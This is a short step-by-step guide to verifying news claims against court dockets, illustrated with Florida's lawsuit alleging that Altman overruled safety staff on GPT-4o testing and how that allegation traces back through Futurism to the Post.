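Every court case has a docket, a numbered list of the papers filed in it. A reader can usually trace a news claim, such as the accusation that Altman overruled his safety staff, to its docket entry in less than half an hour.

1. **Find the sentence in the article that makes the claim, and ignore the headline.** Look for the speaker and the verb. Fox Business attributes this claim to Florida's suit.
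2. **Get the case name, the court and the number.** Top Class Actions (2026) gives Florida's as 2026-CA-000295, in the state's Tenth Judicial Circuit. Federal papers are on PACER, and the free archive CourtListener has copies of many. For state cases, try the court clerk's website or the attorney general's.
3. **Open the paper and search for a distinctive phrase.** "Personally overruled" leads to paragraph 165. Check what kind of paper it is, read the paragraphs on either side, and look near the start for the words "information and belief".
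4. **Follow the footnote, and keep going until you reach a document or someone who was there.** Paragraph 165 leads to Futurism and then to the *Post*, where the accusation is missing. If the trail leads to another lawsuit, count the two as one source until something shows that they are independent.
5. **Read the later docket entries.** An answer may admit or deny the paragraph, an amended complaint may drop it, and a judge may have dismissed the claim it supports.
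6. **Write the claim down with its speaker and its verb.** In this case: "Florida alleges, without naming a source, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o."
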